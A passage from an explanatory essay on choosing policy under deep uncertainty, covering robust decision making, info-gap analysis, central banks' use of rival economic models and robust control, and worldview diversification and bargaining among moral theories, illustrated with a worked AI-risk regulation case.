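where x is recent pollution, x* is the target and W is a warning that pollution is nearing the threshold. The numbers b and c set how strongly regulation reacts. Lempert and Turner found good strategies for each worldview separately, then calculated how each strategy would perform if one of the other worldviews were right. They call the resulting table a utopia–dystopia matrix. The table of expected losses in the worked case is a small version of one, with experts' views in place of worldviews. The aim is to find an adaptive strategy that each group can accept for its own reasons.

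No real stakeholders took part in this exercise. Linnerooth-Bayer (2021), in *On Decision-Analytical Support for Wicked Policy Issues*, compares it with a three-year process that did involve them, in an Italian town at risk of landslides. Researchers grouped the opinions from 43 interviews into three accounts of what was to blame: overdevelopment of the mountain, heavier rain, or a shortage of money. Participants joined the group they agreed with, rewrote its account, and designed their preferred plan with technical experts. The groups then negotiated a compromise package. The compromise suggests that people can agree on measures while disagreeing about the problem, but the groups reached it without the matrix. Linnerooth-Bayer thinks the matrix could have helped in the final negotiation, but also asks whether such sophisticated tools might discourage participation.

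The lake results look fragile. Schönwandt, Kahlen and Lichte (2023), in *Value personas based quantitative decision support*, repeated the analysis of the three worldviews with the same parameters and got significantly different strategies. They found only one efficient strategy for the egalitarian worldview, where Lempert and Turner had found a range. For the hierarchical worldview, some strategies reacted more strongly to pollution than to warnings, the reverse of the original finding. The rerun used different optimisation software and probably different random numbers. It also stopped after 10,000 iterations, as the original had, although preliminary tests suggested that some cases needed about 80,000. Both searches may therefore have stopped too early to find the best strategies.

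### Objections to the method

Critics can fairly say that the choice of futures brings probabilities back in without stating them. Suppose the government in the worked case counts the futures in which each option's regret is 20 or less, with testing duties halving the risk. If it spaces the futures evenly between risks of 0.1% and 25%, strict limits pass in 60% of them and no new rules in 24%. If it uses equal ratios instead, so that 0.1% to 1% gets as many futures as 1% to 10%, strict limits pass in 17% and no new rules in 74%. Neither spacing is neutral, and switching between them reverses the order of these two options. Testing duties come first both times, with 93% and 99%.

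In experiments with a version of the lake problem, the choice of scenarios greatly changed the robustness scores but had a fairly small effect on the ranking of options. That may not hold for other problems, as the worked case shows.

The best reply is to report the boundaries instead of counting futures. The government can tell its experts that testing duties fail above 23.3% if they halve the risk and above 14% if they remove only 30% of it. Each expert can then see which side of the boundary their estimate falls on. Probabilities still matter, but the parties state them openly and need to argue about only one or two numbers. If the experts' estimates fall on both sides of the boundary, the government still needs a rule for choosing.

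A large number of futures also gives little protection against an error in the model that produced them. All 23,508 futures for the Colorado went through the same simulation. Analysts can search for counterexamples, as David Robalino and Robert Lempert did in a 2000 study of climate policy. They tested carbon taxes and technology subsidies in 1,611 futures and found that the combination beat taxes alone unless climate damage was low or new technology spread easily. They then used an algorithm to search for futures that would contradict this finding and found none, but they could search only within their model. Using several models, as Rennels and colleagues did with their 100 structures, is a better safeguard, provided the models don't share a mistake.

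Info-gap analysis, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, is a related method with a more specific weakness. It starts from a best estimate and asks how wrong the estimate could be before an option stopped being good enough. The option that tolerates the largest error wins. In symbols, if m is the best estimate, the robustness of option a is

the largest h for which a is acceptable at every p between m − h and m + h.

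Suppose "acceptable" again means a regret of 20 or less. If the best estimate is 3%, testing duties remain acceptable as long as the estimate is off by no more than 20.3 percentage points. Having no new rules remains acceptable for errors of up to 3 points, and strict limits are unacceptable even if the estimate is exactly right. If the best estimate is 20%, testing duties remain acceptable only for errors of up to 3.3 points, and strict limits for errors of up to 10. The recommended policy switches from testing duties to strict limits when the best estimate passes 16.7%.

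The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticised info-gap on these grounds for years. He argues that it is a form of maximin applied to the neighbourhood of one estimate, and that searching around a poor estimate reveals little about the rest of the range. Defenders can answer that many managers have a usable best estimate and want to know how much error they can tolerate. That is reasonable for an engineer with good measurements, but it doesn't help a government whose experts disagree about where the search should start.

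### Use in AI policy

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues for applying robust decision making to policy on the most capable AI systems. It proposes a public registry in which companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance how they would respond to specified scenarios. Each entry would list what would trigger action, what the organisation would do, and what resources it would commit. The registry's managers could then look for gaps and conflicts before a crisis.

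This would test institutions' plans against scenarios, but it is not a quantitative study like the one on the Colorado River. Others have outlined how a simulation of AI developers, users and regulators might work. As of late 2026 this work still appears to be at the proposal stage, although a less visible study may exist. Such a simulation would be harder to build than a river model, because hydrologists can check simulated reservoirs against decades of measurements, while AI experts disagree about the basic relationships a model would need, including how well any given safeguard works.

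## How central banks choose policy with rival economic models

Central banks can check their models against decades of data, but their economists still disagree about how the economy works. The banks have to set policy every few weeks anyway, so researchers have worked out how formal decision rules would perform for them.

### What the bank sets and what it loses

A central bank sets a short-term interest rate. When it raises the rate, borrowing costs more, households and firms spend less, and inflation tends to fall after a delay. The cost appears in the output gap, the percentage by which output is above or below the level the economy can sustain. Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, write the bank's loss as

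Var(inflation) + λ × Var(output gap) + φ × Var(change in the interest rate),

where Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The numbers λ and φ express how much the bank dislikes unstable output and jumpy interest rates, compared with unstable inflation.

Levin and Williams compare three models of the US economy that differ mainly in the role of expectations. In the forward-looking model, inflation depends on what firms expect, so a believable promise about future interest rates has an immediate effect. In the backward-looking model, inflation depends on past inflation and past output, so promises have no effect and a rate rise takes years to have its full effect. The third model mixes the two.

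Fitting rival models to data does not settle which one is right. Levin, Wieland and Williams (2003), in *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, examined four models estimated on US data. The models imply quite different degrees of persistence in inflation and output, yet almost all of those patterns are consistent with the data.

### Brainard's case for a smaller move

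A central bank can ignore its uncertainty about future shocks when choosing policy if it knows how the economy works and its loss is quadratic (built from squared misses), as *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000) explains. Economists call this certainty equivalence. Brainard (1967) showed in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* that uncertainty about the effect of the policy itself does affect the decision.

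Suppose inflation will end up g points above target if the bank does nothing, and each point on the interest rate lowers it by b points. The bank does not know b, but gives it a mean of m and a standard deviation of s. If it raises the rate by r, the expected squared miss is

E(g − br)² = (g − mr)² + s²r².

The last term grows with the size of the move, because a larger move magnifies the error in b. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives the best move:

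r = mg / (m² + s²) = (g/m) × 1 / (1 + s²/m²).

A bank certain of the effect would choose g/m. Any doubt makes the second factor less than 1, so the bank should do less.

For example, if g = 2 and two equally credible models put b at 0.25 and 0.75, then m is 0.5 and s is 0.25. A bank that ignored the uncertainty about b would raise the rate by 4 points, but Brainard's formula gives 3.2. The smaller move cuts the expected squared miss from 1 to 0.8, but it leaves inflation 0.4 points above target on average.

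Maximin would choose a rate rise of 4 points, because inflation then misses the target by 1 point whichever model is right. Brainard's more cautious rise of 3.2 points guards less well against the worst case, since inflation misses by 1.2 points if the weak-effect model is right.

The economist Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, turned the result into practical advice, which was to work out the right response while ignoring uncertainty "and then do less". *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) reports that he thought this advice extremely wise but admitted that the result was not robust.

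### When doubt calls for a larger move

The main exception is doubt about how long inflation lasts. *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) traces this exception to work by Roger Craine in 1979. Söderström found it again in a dynamic model in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (2002), where doubt about persistence could make the best response stronger, while doubt about the other parameters made it weaker.

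A small change to the example shows why. Suppose the bank now knows that b is 0.5, a move of r costs 0.25r² in lost output, and next year's inflation gap will be k times whatever remains of this year's. The bank minimises

(1 + E[k²]) × (2 − 0.5r)² + 0.25r².

If k is certain to be 0.5, the best move is 2.2 points. If k is equally likely to be 0 or 1, its mean is still 0.5, but the average of k² doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 and the best move rises to 2.4 points. The bank should move further because any inflation it leaves in place might persist in full, and removing that inflation now also removes the uncertainty about how much will persist.

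Caution can also fail because of how the public reacts to it. Banque de France's *A pitfall of cautiousness* (2024) describes a model in which a cautious bank ends up moving rates as far as it otherwise would have, but with inflation further from target. If people take time to recognise the inflationary shock, the bank can start slowly, though it must eventually set the same rate.

It also matters whether a bank can reverse its decision. Interest rates cannot fall far below zero, so a bank that raises them too early may lack room to cut later, while a bank that waits too long can still raise them quickly. Evans, Fisher and colleagues (2015) calculated that this risk justified delaying the first rate rise by two to three quarters under the conditions at the time. To act cautiously, a bank therefore needs to know which part of its model is in doubt and which mistakes it could undo.

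### Robust control

Brainard's bank has a probability for each value of b. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent worked on the problem of a bank that has one model it roughly trusts and cannot list all the ways in which it might be wrong. They adapted robust control, a method from engineering. The bank keeps its reference model but imagines an opponent who distorts the model's probabilities so as to make the chosen policy perform badly. The opponent has to pay for each distortion, at a price based on relative entropy. For a reference distribution p and a distorted distribution q, this is

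relative entropy = Σ q log(q/p),

which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they move apart. The bank then picks the policy that minimises

the maximum over q of [expected loss under q − θ × relative entropy].

The parameter θ sets the opponent's penalty for distorting the bank's probabilities. If θ is very high, the opponent changes nothing and the bank minimises expected loss. If θ is very low, the bank's policy is close to maximin. In between, the opponent's best distortion multiplies each probability by e^(L/θ), where L is the loss in that case, and rescales the results to add up to 1, so the worst cases gain the most weight.

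In the worked case, with equal weights on the three views as the reference distribution, testing duties and strict limits tie at a θ of about 63, and strict limits rank higher at any lower θ. At the tie, the opponent raises the weight on the 25% view from 33% to 76% against testing duties, but only to 51% against strict limits, which lose less under that view. This is the exponential smooth ambiguity rule in another form, with θ equal to 1/a. It gives the same ranking, but here the reason is the government's fear that its weights are wrong.

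Hansen and Sargent choose θ by asking how easily a statistician could tell the distorted model from the reference model. The analyst simulates data from each model, for as many quarters as the bank has records, and uses a statistical test to guess which model produced each dataset. An error rate of 50% means the models are indistinguishable, while a rate near zero means the bank would already have noticed the difference. The analyst might then set θ so that the error rate for the worst-case model is still 10% or 20%. Suppose shocks follow a bell curve and the distortion moves their mean by a fifth of a standard deviation. The error rate is then 16% with 100 quarters of data and 2% with 400.

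In its present form, the method separates ambiguity, which is doubt about which model is best, from misspecification, which is doubt about whether each model's own probabilities are right (Hansen, *Robust Policy Assessment and Intertemporal Valuation*, lecture slides, August 2026). One parameter penalizes the opponent for shifting weight between models, and another penalizes it for distorting the probabilities inside a model.

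In the worked case, shifting weight between the three experts is the first kind of distortion. The second kind would matter even if all the experts agreed on 3%. If the government let an opponent distort that figure, testing duties would remain the best option at a penalty of 500, but strict limits would be best at 300. A survey of how much the experts disagree would give the government no information about this second risk.

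Hansen applies the method to climate policy and research spending. He advises analysts to vary both penalties, inspect the resulting worst-case distributions, and include one source of doubt at a time to see which affects the policy most. The worst-case distribution does not represent the policymaker's beliefs, but an implausible one is a sign that θ is too low.

Critics have complained that robust control leads to aggressive policy, contrary to Brainard's advice, but the economist Gadi Barlevy argues in *Policymaking under uncertainty* that it does not always do so. A more serious problem is that robust control usually guards only against models close to one reference model. Levin and Williams cite rules that another researcher had designed to be robust to errors in the parameters of the forward-looking model. Those rules made the economy unstable in the backward-looking model.

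### Averaging models and testing rules across them

William Brock, Steven Durlauf and Kenneth West set out an alternative in 2003, which is to keep several models and average over them. Cogley and Sargent (2004), in *The Conquest of U.S. Inflation*, use a simple version:

1. Give each model a starting probability.
2. When new data arrive, multiply each model's probability by the probability it had given to those data, then rescale so that the results add up to 1.
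3. Choose the policy with the lowest weighted average loss.

If two models start with equal weight and one gave the new data twice the probability that the other did, its weight rises to two thirds. A simpler model gets more weight than one with many adjustable parameters if it fits the data about as well.

Other researchers, instead of weighting the models, took the best policy rule for one model and tested it in the others. In *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 1998), rules that adjusted the interest rate from its previous level in response to inflation and the output gap worked well in all four models. Rules with twelve parameters did slightly better in the model used to design them, but two of them did much worse in one of the other models because they had been fitted to details that the other models did not share.

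The 2003 study by Levin and colleagues tested forecast-based interest rate rules in five models. When the bank gave output a weight of one third, the best rule for a small theoretical model produced a loss 174% above the benchmark in one of the estimated models. The best rule for that estimated model produced a loss 831% above the benchmark in the theoretical one. One simple rule was more reliable. It raises the interest rate by 0.4 points for each point by which forecast inflation a year ahead exceeds the target, and by another 0.4 for each point of the output gap. Its loss was within 20% of the benchmark in all five models when the weight on output was one third or one. But when the bank cared only about inflation, its loss was 278% above the benchmark in one model and 379% above in another.

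All five models assumed that people forecast rationally. Levin and Williams therefore included a backward-looking model. Rules of this kind often made it unstable, with inflation and output swinging further and further from target. The table shows how far each rule's loss exceeds the best possible loss in each model, with a weight of 1 on output and 0.5 on interest rate changes. "Inertia" is how much of the previous interest rate the rule carries over into the new one.

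| Rule designed for | Inertia | Forward-looking model | Mixed model | Backward-looking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking model | 1.5 | 4% | 48% | unstable |
| Mixed model | 0.9 | 24% | 10% | 581% |
| Backward-looking model | 0.1 | 50% | 32% | 1% |
| Average of the three | 0.6 | 26% | 15% | 12% |
| Worst of the three (maximin) | 0.9 | 27% | 10% | 89% |

For comparison, the US economy's loss on this measure was about 125% higher in the 1970s than in the 1990s. The rule designed for the average is not the best in any model, but it is acceptable in all of them. It also performed fairly well in five other models not used to design it, with excess losses of 5% to 52%. No simple rule did well in all three models if the bank cared only about inflation.

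The maximin rule concentrates on the mixed model because losses there are high whatever the bank does. Compared with the averaging rule, it reduces the loss in that model from 22.5 to 21.5 but raises the loss in the backward-looking model from 12.7 to 21.5. The averaging rule's largest regret is 3.0, much lower than the maximin rule's 10.2.

Levin and Williams explain these results by what they call fault tolerance, which is how slowly the loss rises as a policy moves away from the best one for a given model. A compromise works if each model has a range of policies that keep the loss small and these ranges overlap. If they don't overlap, every policy performs badly in at least one model, and no method of weighting the models can remove the conflict.

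### Why discredited models could govern policy in the 1970s

US inflation stayed high through the 1970s, although the evidence for a model that recommended low inflation was already strong. Cogley and Sargent offer an explanation based on model averaging. They follow an imaginary central bank that updates its weights every quarter from 1960 on three models of inflation and unemployment:

- The Samuelson–Solow model allows the bank to buy permanently lower unemployment with higher inflation.
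- The Solow–Tobin model allows this only for a time.
- In the Lucas–Sargent model, only unexpected inflation affects unemployment. Planned inflation achieves nothing, so the best policy is zero inflation.

The bank started with 98% of the weight on Samuelson–Solow. In the early 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together, which that model had not predicted. The weight on Lucas–Sargent rose from almost zero in the late 1960s to about a half by 1973 and almost 1 by 1975. Even so, the bank's best policy at the end of 1975 was to lower inflation only from 7.75% to 6.25% over two years.

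The central bank avoided going straight to zero inflation because two of its three models predicted that doing so would cause unemployment on the scale of the Great Depression. On the estimates for 1975, lowering inflation by one point for two years would reduce output by about a quarter of a year's production in one model and nearly three fifths in the other. For most of the period before 1985, at least one of the two implied an infinite expected loss from a permanent zero-inflation policy. The bank averaged losses across the models, and any positive weight on an infinite loss makes the average infinite, so it avoided the policy however improbable that model was. Averaging therefore behaved much like maximin. Changing the starting weights hardly altered the recommended policy.

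A finite loss can have the same effect if it is large enough. Suppose the loss from a catastrophe in the worked case were 100,000 instead of 1,000. A weight of only 0.7% on the 25% view would then be enough for the government to choose strict limits over testing duties, even if everyone else put the risk at zero.

This reconstruction shows that high inflation could have been a reasonable precaution, but not that officials reasoned this way. Economists have other explanations, including political motives and a productivity slowdown that the Federal Reserve noticed late. *Learning and the Great Inflation*, by Carboni and Ellison, gives the precautionary explanation some support. It finds that a model in which the Federal Reserve learns fits the period better if policy also responds to the uncertainty the Federal Reserve perceives. The timing is less convincing, because zero inflation did not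 appear safe under both of the older models until 1985, after inflation had already fallen sharply.

The infinite losses also depend on the convenient assumption that the bank expects to follow today's rule forever, although it revises the rule every quarter. Discounting the future more heavily would remove them only if the discount rate were about 45% a quarter. A more practical remedy is to drop any model whose probability falls below a set threshold, a method known as Occam's window. This also addresses another danger Cogley and Sargent mention, which is that a bank that keeps adding exotic models may find that no policy is safe in all of them. But someone has to justify the threshold, because it determines whether an unlikely disaster counts at all.

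### What central banks do in practice

In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2024), its vice chair Philip Jefferson described two lines of research. In one, researchers work out the best policy and then adjust it for uncertainty, as Brainard did. In the other, they look for simple rules that perform well across many models. He noted that gradual moves are right in many circumstances but not all.

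Both approaches have influenced practice, mostly as background to a committee's judgement. The Federal Reserve regularly publishes what several simple rules would prescribe, but its policymakers need not follow them. In the strategy statement it adopted in August 2025, it aims for a policy that works across a broad range of economic conditions, but does not define robustness by a formula. Under the European Central Bank's 2025 strategy, decisions should take account of risks around the most likely path, partly through scenarios and sensitivity analysis.

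The Bank of England published two scenarios alongside its main forecast in May 2025, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation. These correspond to a real dispute about how the economy works, but the bank did not use a formal rule to combine them. In August 2025, four of its nine policymakers voted for a quarter-point cut, four for no change and one for a half-point cut. They had to vote again, and the quarter-point cut won five to four.

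None of these banks publishes a penalty parameter or a set of model weights that determines its decision. The Bank of Canada may have come closest in the 1990s, when its main forecasting model contained a reference rule for interest rates. Levin and colleagues report that even this rule was a rough benchmark and not the sole basis for policy. Formal methods probably influence which policies a committee considers more than which one it picks, though outsiders can't easily check this.

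### What carries over to one-off risks

Testing policies across models also works well for risks such as an AI catastrophe, because it doesn't require assigning probabilities to the models. The choice of models matters more than their number. Some rules looked safer than they were when tested on five models that shared an assumption about expectations, and testing them on one model without that assumption revealed the problem.

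Learning the weights from data would work poorly for the government in the worked case. A central bank gets new figures every quarter, and in Cogley and Sargent's account a few years of them were enough to overturn its favourite model. But if the government started with equal weights and the whole period passed without a catastrophe, the weights on the 0.1%, 3% and 25% views would only move to 37%, 36% and 28%. Setting θ by statistical detection fails for a similar reason. Without relevant observations, the test's error rate is 50% for every distortion, so the data don't limit which distortions the opponent can choose. Officials would have to choose θ as a matter of policy.

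Brainard's formula does not apply to the worked case either. It relies on policy being able to overshoot, as it can with inflation, which can end up too low as well as too high. The risk of catastrophe cannot be too low, and expected loss falls in proportion to the risk a policy removes. Testing duties that are equally likely to remove 10% or 90% of the risk have the same expected loss as duties certain to remove half, so doubt about their effect is no reason to do less.

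## Giving each worldview a weight, a budget or a vote

A real panel rarely divides as neatly as the three views in the worked case. Suppose the government asks ten experts, and seven say 25%, two say 3% and one says 0.1%. Their plain average is 18.1%, which favours strict limits. Weighting the three views equally produced 9.4%, which favoured testing duties.

If the seven trained in the same field and rely on the same argument, the last six add little to what the first told the government. Giving each expert equal weight then favours the larger camp, or the one the organisers found easier to recruit. This is the reason to weigh worldviews instead of individuals. But if the seven had reached 25% independently, their agreement would be real evidence, and grouping them would waste it.

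### Drawing the groups and weighting them

Karnofsky points out in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) that uncertainty about facts, values and methods can be hard to separate within a worldview. To find the worldviews on a panel, analysts can ask many related questions and group the experts who tend to answer alike, or they can group experts by the premise their estimates depend on. The second method seems safer, since two people can give the same number for opposite reasons.

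Neither method settles how many groups there are, and the number can decide the result. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone who is 90% confident in utilitarianism and 10% confident in egoism, but divides the 90% equally among ten versions of utilitarianism. Each version gets 9%, so someone following the most probable theory would choose egoism. Giving each group an equal share has a similar flaw. If the government in the worked case counted the 25% camp as four schools of thought, it would have six groups with an average of 17.2%, and would choose strict limits. The remedy is to divide the parent group's weight among its subgroups.

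There are three common ways to set the weights, and each leaves something important out:

- *Track record.* The government can score each group on questions that time has already settled. Suppose the three groups gave probabilities of 40%, 60% and 80% to each of three unrelated developments, and all three happened. Updating from equal weights gives the most concerned group 65%, which raises the average to 17.0% and tips the choice to strict limits. But none of those questions was about catastrophe. The calculation assumes that whoever is right about the pace of a technology is also right about whether its failures are recoverable, and those are separate beliefs.
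- *Equal shares.* These need no evidence and are easy to defend in public. They say nothing about which group is more likely to be right, and they depend entirely on how analysts drew the groups.
- *The decision maker's own credence* (degree of belief). In January 2018 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy suggested weighting a worldview by the probability that one would endorse it after extensive reflection, and admitted that this is a major and subjective judgement. For an unprecedented event, such a weight mostly shows whom the minister finds persuasive, and the next minister may differ.

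A government could reasonably start by giving each worldview an equal share, adjust the shares modestly for each worldview's track record, and publish the range of weights that would leave its choice unchanged.

### Expected value with a cap

The simplest way to use the weights is to take a weighted average of the groups' probabilities and minimise expected loss, with a cap on each worldview's weight like the earlier cap on each view. With the ten experts above, weighting the groups by size gives the most concerned group 70% of the weight. If the cap is 50% and the other two groups share the excess in proportion to their size, the average probability falls from 18.1% to 13.5% and testing duties become the best option again.

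Even with a cap on its weight, a group can still dominate the decision through the size of the losses it expects. Open Philanthropy gives an example in which worldview A has 80% credence and worldview B has 20%, but the best opportunities under B, if it is correct, are 1,000 times as good. Expected value then favours B by 250 to 1, and B would still be far ahead if its weight were cut to 5%.

Whether that is a fault depends on the kind of disagreement. If two groups measure harm in the same units and disagree about how much will occur, the larger figure should count for more. If they disagree about what matters, there may be no common unit in which one stake is 1,000 times the other. The disagreement in the worked case is purely factual, so its three views share a scale and averaging them makes sense. Much of the literature on splitting and bargaining starts from moral disagreement, where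 a shared scale is in doubt.

### Splitting a budget

A decision maker with money to spend can give each worldview a share and let its adherents decide how to spend it, instead of combining the worldviews. The best-known example is Open Philanthropy, which calls this practice worldview diversification. It was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025 and directed over $1 billion that year, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

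Karnofsky, its co-founder, explained the problem in 2016 by comparing charities. One could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100, while campaigns for caged hens improved the equivalent of a year of a hen's life for about a cent. The campaigns are 10,000 times as effective if hens matter as much as humans and worthless if hens have no moral weight, so almost any definite view of how much hens matter would direct all the money to one or the other.

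His first reason for splitting it anyway was diminishing returns. He guessed that, for causes such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, ten times the money might do only twice the good. Suppose there are ten worldviews and ten equal shares of money, and the first share does 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 unit under each of the others. Giving all ten shares to the best worldview does 10 units of good, while giving one share to each does 5 + 9 = 14. On these assumptions, concentrating the money does more good only if the best worldview offers more than nine times as much as each of the others.

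The second reason was fairness. People with different values, negotiating before they knew who would be rich, might agree that whoever ended up with most of the money would fund everyone's best causes. He also valued being able to change course later, since staff would already know several fields. He did not recommend the approach to someone giving $100,000 a year, or to anyone confident that one cause was far better than the rest.

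By 2018 Open Philanthropy had changed its method and treated an equal split between worldviews as a rough starting point. It proposed adjusting the shares for its credence in each worldview, the value at stake and deals between worldviews. It expected more than half the money to go to improving the long-term future and planned to set aside about 10% for straightforward charity. *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, by Good Ventures, the foundation that provided the money, describes imagining that each share belongs to a different person.

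Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now lists four worldviews, centred on global health, catastrophic risk, scientific progress and animals. It gives moral disagreement as the most compelling reason to diversify. Coefficient Giving divides money among the worldviews by how credible each seems overall. It accepts that this will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard" and offers no precise formula, so outsiders can't check whether a given split follows from its reasons.

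*A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere, 2023) objects that fixed budgets imply inconsistent exchange rates between causes. Suppose a funder measures the good done by two causes in "greens" and "reds". If it chooses 10 greens over 2 reds, and 3 reds over 5 greens, it must value a green at between 0.2 and 0.6 reds. If the next year, with the same budgets but different opportunities, it chooses a grant worth 3 greens over one of the same size worth 4 reds, it must value a green at more than 1.33 reds. Had it instead bought the 5 greens in the first year and the 4 reds in the second, it would have ended up with 2 more greens and 1 more red.

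This is a strong objection because it holds even if greens and reds can't be measured on a common scale. It matters less in practice because a funder making the first choice doesn't know what next year will offer. Stable budgets also help specialist staff plan. Sempere concedes that estimates for speculative long-term causes are very rudimentary, and that trading between budgets would fix the flaw, but he considers trading a hack and would prefer that the funder estimate relative values directly.

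A trade within a single year is easier to arrange. Suppose the government in the worked case also has 90 units for research and gives 30 to each worldview. Each group has a favourite project that yields one point per unit by its own standards and nothing by the others'. A shared testing laboratory would yield 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4 points per unit for the sceptical, middle and concerned groups.

| Group | Favourite project | Points if each group spends its own 30 | Points if all 90 go to the laboratory |
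|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | Everyday product faults | 30 | 45 |
| Middle | Incident reporting | 30 | 72 |
| Concerned | Emergency containment | 30 | 36 |

Every group gains from the trade, and nobody has to compare one group's points with another's. The agreement has to be binding, because the concerned group would get 54 points if it took its 30 units back while the others kept to it. The trade also depends on the weights. With 70% of the money, the concerned group could get 63 points alone, so it would refuse to put everything into the laboratory. The other two would still gain by pooling their 27 units.

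### Indivisible choices and measures that cancel out

Splitting resources between worldviews only works if a partial effort does some good. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend dividing resources in proportion to one's credence in each moral theory, but also show where this fails. In one of their cases, floodwater threatens 10 giraffes trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Using all the bricks to block one shaft saves the animals in it. If the bricks are divided between the shafts, all 30 animals die, which is the worst result under both theories.

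A choice between laws can have the same structure. If a catastrophe would cross regional borders, strict limits in only half the country might have half the cost of nationwide limits but provide hardly any of the protection. The government then has to choose one policy for everyone.

Splitting a budget between worldviews can also fund projects that cancel each other out. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor undecided between a theory that favours creating happy people and one that condemns creating anyone. If she divides her money between a fertility programme and a contraception programme, the effects offset each other, and the result is no better than doing nothing on either theory. Both theories rank giving everything to malaria nets above this split, although neither ranks nets first. A government would make the same mistake if it let sceptics spend half a fund on speeding up a technology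 and concerned experts spend the other half on slowing it down.

### Bargaining and voting among imagined delegates

Cases like these suggest that the worldviews' representatives should negotiate before anyone spends or legislates. Bostrom (2009) proposed a parliament of moral theories as a metaphor. In Newberry and Ord's version, each theory sends delegates in proportion to the decision maker's credence in it, and the delegates can trade votes and propose compromises. They then vote, and each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the vote. This lottery gives minorities some bargaining power, because a majority that refuses to compromise might lose.

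Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a formula from the mathematician John Nash. The delegates choose the option a that maximises

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(a) − dₙ)^pₙ,

where uᵢ(a) is how good option a is under theory i, dᵢ is how good the fallback is if talks fail, and pᵢ is the credence in that theory. No theory may end up worse off than under the fallback. Since the gains are multiplied, an option that gives everyone a fair amount tends to beat one that gives a single theory a lot. Multiplying all of one theory's values by ten changes nothing, so a theory can't dominate by claiming enormous stakes.

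All these models concern moral disagreement, whereas Open Philanthropy's worldviews mix moral and factual beliefs. Extending these models to a factual dispute loses information if they ignore the size of the stakes, because experts who use the same units are disagreeing about a real quantity.

In the worked case, the result depends on the voting procedure. If the options are compared in pairs, with one vote per view, testing duties beat the option of no new rules by two to one, because only the sceptic objects. They beat strict limits by the same margin, because only the most concerned expert objects. If each expert instead votes once for their favourite, all three options tie.

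Two-way voting follows the middle view here, however extreme the others are. If the highest estimate were 95% instead of 25%, the expected loss under that view would be 485 for testing duties and 250 for strict limits. Testing duties would still win both votes, but the equal-weight average would switch to strict limits. Voting therefore rewards exaggeration less than averaging does, but it also ignores justified alarm.

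Now suppose the rule is unanimity and the fallback is no new rules. Testing duties improve matters by 5 under the 3% view and by 115 under the 25% view, but make them worse by 9.5 under the sceptic's view, so the sceptic vetoes them. They can pass only in a package that includes something worth at least 9.5 under the sceptic's view. Paying the sceptic personally would not offset the loss, which falls on the public. The package could instead repeal an older rule that costs 12 and that the sceptic considers useless. The concerned expert might accept this even if the old rule did some good.

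Unanimity preserves whichever of the three options is the fallback, because each option is best under one view and the expert who holds that view would veto any change. If strict limits were due to take effect automatically, for example, the most concerned expert would veto the other two options.

Delegates who expected a lottery would behave differently. The table compares the options with a one-third chance for each view to choose its favourite.

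| Outcome | Loss under 0.1% | Loss under 3% | Loss under 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery between the three favourites | 23.9 | 40.3 | 165 |
| No new rules | 1 | 30 | 250 |
| Testing duties | **10.5** | **25** | **135** |
| Strict limits | 60.2 | 66 | 110 |

Testing duties are the only option that improves on the lottery under every view, and Nash's formula also selects them. The compromise depends on the weights. If the concerned delegates had 70% of the votes, the middle group 20% and the sceptics 10%, the lottery's expected loss under the 25% view would fall to 129, so the concerned delegates would reject testing duties.

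The outcome therefore depends heavily on the fallback, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that nothing obvious determines what it should be when the negotiation is imaginary. They also note that the result can change when the delegates bargain over several decisions together, because each side can then concede what it cares about less. In simple cases, the formula also rates dividing a budget and tossing a weighted coin for all of it equally, which most people who want to divide a budget would not accept. Their 2019 draft tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected value for moral theories. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, calls the comparison an open question.

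### Agreeing on a measure but not on the reasons

Sometimes the sides do not need to bargain because they already want the same measure. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement. The parties agree on a practical step and leave the underlying theory unresolved, which is useful when the theoretical dispute looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a standard example, since its supporters disagreed about where rights come from. Authors with opposed views of AI have tried something similar in a joint statement.

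In the worked case, the sceptic's objection to testing duties amounts to only 9.5 units. If the tests also prevented 10 units of ordinary harm, such as faulty products, the sceptic would come out 0.5 ahead and could support them without believing in the catastrophe. Looking for such side benefits may be easier than negotiating compensation, and the government can check them against ordinary accident data.

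Such agreements can break down when the parties' reasons affect the details. A sceptic who wants fewer product faults and an expert who fears catastrophe can both vote for "testing", then disagree about which tests to run and what should happen if one fails. If the government satisfies the sceptic by testing only for everyday faults, the duties may no longer halve the risk of catastrophe, which was the expert's reason for supporting them. The parties don't have to settle their disagreement about theory, but before they vote they need to write down what the tests must cover.

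## The case for maximising expected value instead

Maximin, minimax regret and bargaining let a government act without settling on one probability. Defenders of expected-value reasoning argue that a government following maximin or minimax regret has still chosen a probability, but has avoided having to defend it. In the worked case, minimax regret selects testing duties, as would anyone maximising expected value who put the risk between 2% and 16.7%. Maximin selects strict limits, as would anyone maximising expected value who put the risk above 16.7%.

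### The complete class theorem

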